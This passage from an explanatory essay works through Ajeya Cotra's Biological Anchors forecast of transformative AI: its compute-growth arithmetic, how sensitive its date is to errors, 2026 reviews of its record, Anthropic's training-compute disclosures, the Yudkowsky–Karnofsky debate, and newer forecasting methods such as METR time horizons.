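To find the year, Cotra projected three trends. According to Epoch AI, she expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, again up to a limit.

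Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. After 2025 it is

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/3 to 1/2) ≈ 2.4 to 2.6 times a year

GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon median is 3 × 10¹¹ times higher. At these rates, effective compute would grow that much in 27 to 31 years, between 2047 and 2051. This crude estimate ignores the early jump in spending, the later limits and all the other anchors, but its result is very close to the median of the full calculation, which gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

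### How far an error moves the date

If effective compute grows g-fold each year, an error by a factor of E in the required training compute moves the date by

log E / log g years

According to a later comparison of the forecast with real trends, Cotra assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, while actual growth was 10.7-fold. The 3.6 is higher than the 2.4 to 2.6 above, probably because it includes the fast growth she expected before 2025. A tenfold error in training compute moves the date by 1.8 years at the assumed rate and by about one year at the actual rate.

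An error in the brain-compute estimate has a larger effect, because Cotra uses the estimate twice. If the brain figure is ten times too low, each subjective second of training takes ten times as much compute. The system also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8 times as many examples. The training compute therefore rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

| Change | Effect on training compute | Shift at 3.6-fold growth | Shift at 10.7-fold growth |
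|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute ten times higher | 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Brain estimate ten times higher | 63 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Brain estimate a thousand times higher | 250,000 | 9.7 years | 5.2 years |
| Brain estimate from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 16 million | 12.9 years | 7.0 years |
| Long horizon instead of short | 10 million | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |

The shifts for the brain estimate apply to the three anchors that assume a brain-sized network. The shifts would be a little over half as large for the lifetime and genome anchors, which use the brain figure only once.

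The amount of training data a larger system needs is uncertain. If data had to grow in direct proportion to size, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would multiply training compute by 100, and the shifts would be 3.6 and 1.9 years instead of 3.2 and 1.7. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a later study of systems that learn by trial and error, found that training compute still followed a power law in the system's size, with a similar exponent, but that the multiplier varied a lot between tasks. This supports the form of Cotra's equation more than any particular value of H.

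The effective horizon, H, depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the training goes to skills that take about a second, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next-longest skills, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. H is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. This difference changes the training compute by a factor of about 150,000, which moves the forecast date by more than nine years at the slower growth rate.

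Moving from one end of Carlsmith's range of brain estimates to the other shifts the date by more than a decade at the growth rate Cotra expected. The choice of horizon matters about as much, and an error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast. Effective compute would rise from GPT-3's level to the medium-horizon median by about 2041 with 3.6-fold annual growth, or by about 2031 with 10.7-fold growth.

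### What the forecast got wrong

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast's record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought its premises had held up well, since spending and hardware prices had roughly followed the predicted paths and larger training runs had kept producing more capable systems. But the predicted date looked about twenty years too late, which he blamed on the forecast's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of her model, had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. The true figure was about 200%, a tripling each year.

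The estimate of 10.7-fold growth comes from John Crox, who compared Davidson's model with newer data in 2025. It is the product of 3.6-fold growth in actual computation and 3.0-fold growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra's total for the two together was 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and reality. Part of the rest comes from companies training for longer, which the forecast left out.

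Cotra based her estimate mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative task, reasoning that researchers can improve more easily on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency gains are larger on harder tasks, where there is more left to improve. Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains only about 30% of the error in this term, so the study's unadjusted rate would still have been far too pessimistic.

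She had also warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The model used a single fixed number for the rate of that progress, so its final spread of dates didn't fully reflect her doubts. As Alexander notes, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had pointed this out earlier and concluded that the forecast was overconfident.

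When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Alexander found this encouraging because it matched what many forecasters now expect. The match is weak confirmation, though, since the same recent progress shaped both the numbers and the forecasters' expectations. Cotra defined transformative AI as something that would raise economic growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. That had not happened by December 2026, so the original forecast hasn't strictly failed.

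### Capable models with little training compute

Newer evidence from Anthropic supports Alexander's diagnosis. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes the reinforcement learning done after initial training on text. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

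The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports further comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may have needed more computation for similar results.

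Comparing 10²⁶ with the anchors requires converting it into the computation that 2020 algorithms would have needed. Six years of progress at Cotra's rate of 30% a year multiplies it by about 5. At the later estimate of 3.0-fold a year, the multiplier is 3⁶, or about 730.

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ |
| The same, converted at 1.3-fold progress a year | 5 × 10²⁶ |
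| The same, converted at 3.0-fold progress a year | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ |
| Short-horizon anchor | 10³¹ |
| Medium-horizon anchor | 3 × 10³⁴ |

At the faster rate, these models could have passed the median of the lifetime anchor, but they are still more than a hundred times below the short-horizon one. Alexander wrote in February that AI systems could already do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and would soon manage tasks that take a full day. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful for AI research were still rising quickly.

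The 10²⁶ figure also makes it unlikely that these models are anywhere near the size Cotra assumed. Training usually takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 56 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the number used to train GPT-3. The models must be much smaller unless each token passes through only a small part of the network. Systems well below the size of a brain, by Cotra's measure, can evidently do work that takes skilled people hours. It is still unknown whether smaller systems can also do everything a transformative system would have to do.

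Alexander concludes from progress on longer tasks that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out. This conclusion seems premature, because the length of a task a model can finish is different from the horizon over which it needs feedback in training. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now work for hours would be evidence for a short effective horizon. But recent models have also had reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much of this ability came from short-horizon training.

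### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The best-known critic of the method is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. His 2021 essay, which *Biological Anchors* discusses at length, calls such estimates "The Trick That Never Works". He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and once gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

He mainly argues that brains and machines use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses doesn't help estimate how much the other needs. He gives energy as an example, since nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does. In his view, Cotra's parameters describe one way of building AI, and the first system to succeed may not have those parameters. He also doubted that a GPT-style network would keep improving if companies only made it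 bigger, and guessed that it would level off at not much better than GPT-4.

Holden Karnofsky, then the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's calculation is meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. It estimates when a company could afford one very wasteful way of creating transformative AI. If somebody finds a cheaper way first, the date comes sooner. Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods is therefore a reason to treat 2050 as late, but the calculation is still worth keeping. On the comparison with energy, Karnofsky said he would also take forecasts based on power use seriously if AI performance had risen steadily with power use and had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's consumption.

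Yudkowsky answered that a calculation gives an upper bound only if the method it describes would work. Karnofsky accepts part of this in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He lists the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck as a possible flaw, since developers may not find a practical way to give a system enough attempts at the hardest tasks. Cotra treated the result as a rough central estimate, because some of her simplifications made it too early and others too late.

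The insect comparisons support Yudkowsky on one point, because the ratio of machine to animal computation varied enormously with the task and the network's design. But different methods don't always need wildly different amounts of computation, as the walking network with none of the fly's wiring showed.

The worm is more of a problem for Karnofsky's bound, which assumes that somebody will build a working system soon after enough computation becomes affordable. Computers have been fast enough to run a simple model of the worm since the 1980s, so by that reasoning a complete simulation should have arrived long ago. It hasn't, mainly because modellers lack measurements of the living animal.

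AI companies are in a better position than the worm modellers were. They don't have to reproduce a particular nervous system, and they have plentiful training data and vastly more money. So the worm work doesn't refute the bound for AI, but it does show that the bound depends on a claim about bottlenecks. That claim has held up well for language models since 2020. The fly models neither support nor undermine it, because none of them does most of what a fly does.

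So far, Karnofsky appears to have been more right about method and Yudkowsky about timing. Alexander judges that by early 2026 no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared, and that performance had continued to improve fairly predictably with effective compute. Yudkowsky's specific guess about GPT-4 is harder to judge, because later models added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before answering. But he had also argued that AI would come well before 2050, either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because people found new ones, and the first now looks likely. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, an upper bound of 2050 would still be correct, but it would have been of little use to anyone preparing for that arrival.

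### Forecasting without brains

Forecasters now have capable systems to measure, so they need a biological starting point much less. Ahuja and Schmidt argued in 2023 that the anchors had become less informative than they were two years earlier because people could extrapolate from AI's actual progress.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps the second half of Cotra's method, the projections for algorithms, investment and hardware. It replaces the anchors with an estimate of training compute based on how language models' errors shrink as the models grow. This estimate requires a judgment about how small a language model's errors must be before it can transform the economy, rather than a figure for the brain. With its default settings, the forecast gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

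The most widely used alternative is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers measure how long tasks take skilled people and find the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. A forecaster can then extend the trend in this length. If it doubles every d months, growth from one day to n days takes d × log₂(n) months.

This method has a similar problem to the choice of anchor, because forecasters have to choose a target horizon. According to Alexander, the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would need horizons of between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Going from 20 working days to 80 adds only two doublings, so disagreement over the target moves the forecast date much less than disagreement over training horizons did in Cotra's forecast.

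The trend may also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined benchmark index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more carefully by fitting several curves to older results and checking which best predicts newer ones. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes this to models that reason before they answer. A forecaster who fitted a straight line in early 2024 would have underestimated later progress, much as Cotra underestimated progress in algorithms.

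Measurement is also becoming harder, which is one of the main conclusions of Kinniment and colleagues' November update. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Companies can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed setting shared limits based on it. But it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, which seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

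Many newer forecasts also include a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model already had one, and it brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Outsiders can now try to measure the strength of the loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret the evidence they saw. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs stop growing. If he is right, algorithmic progress, the least studied term in Cotra's forecast, will also be the hardest to extrapolate.
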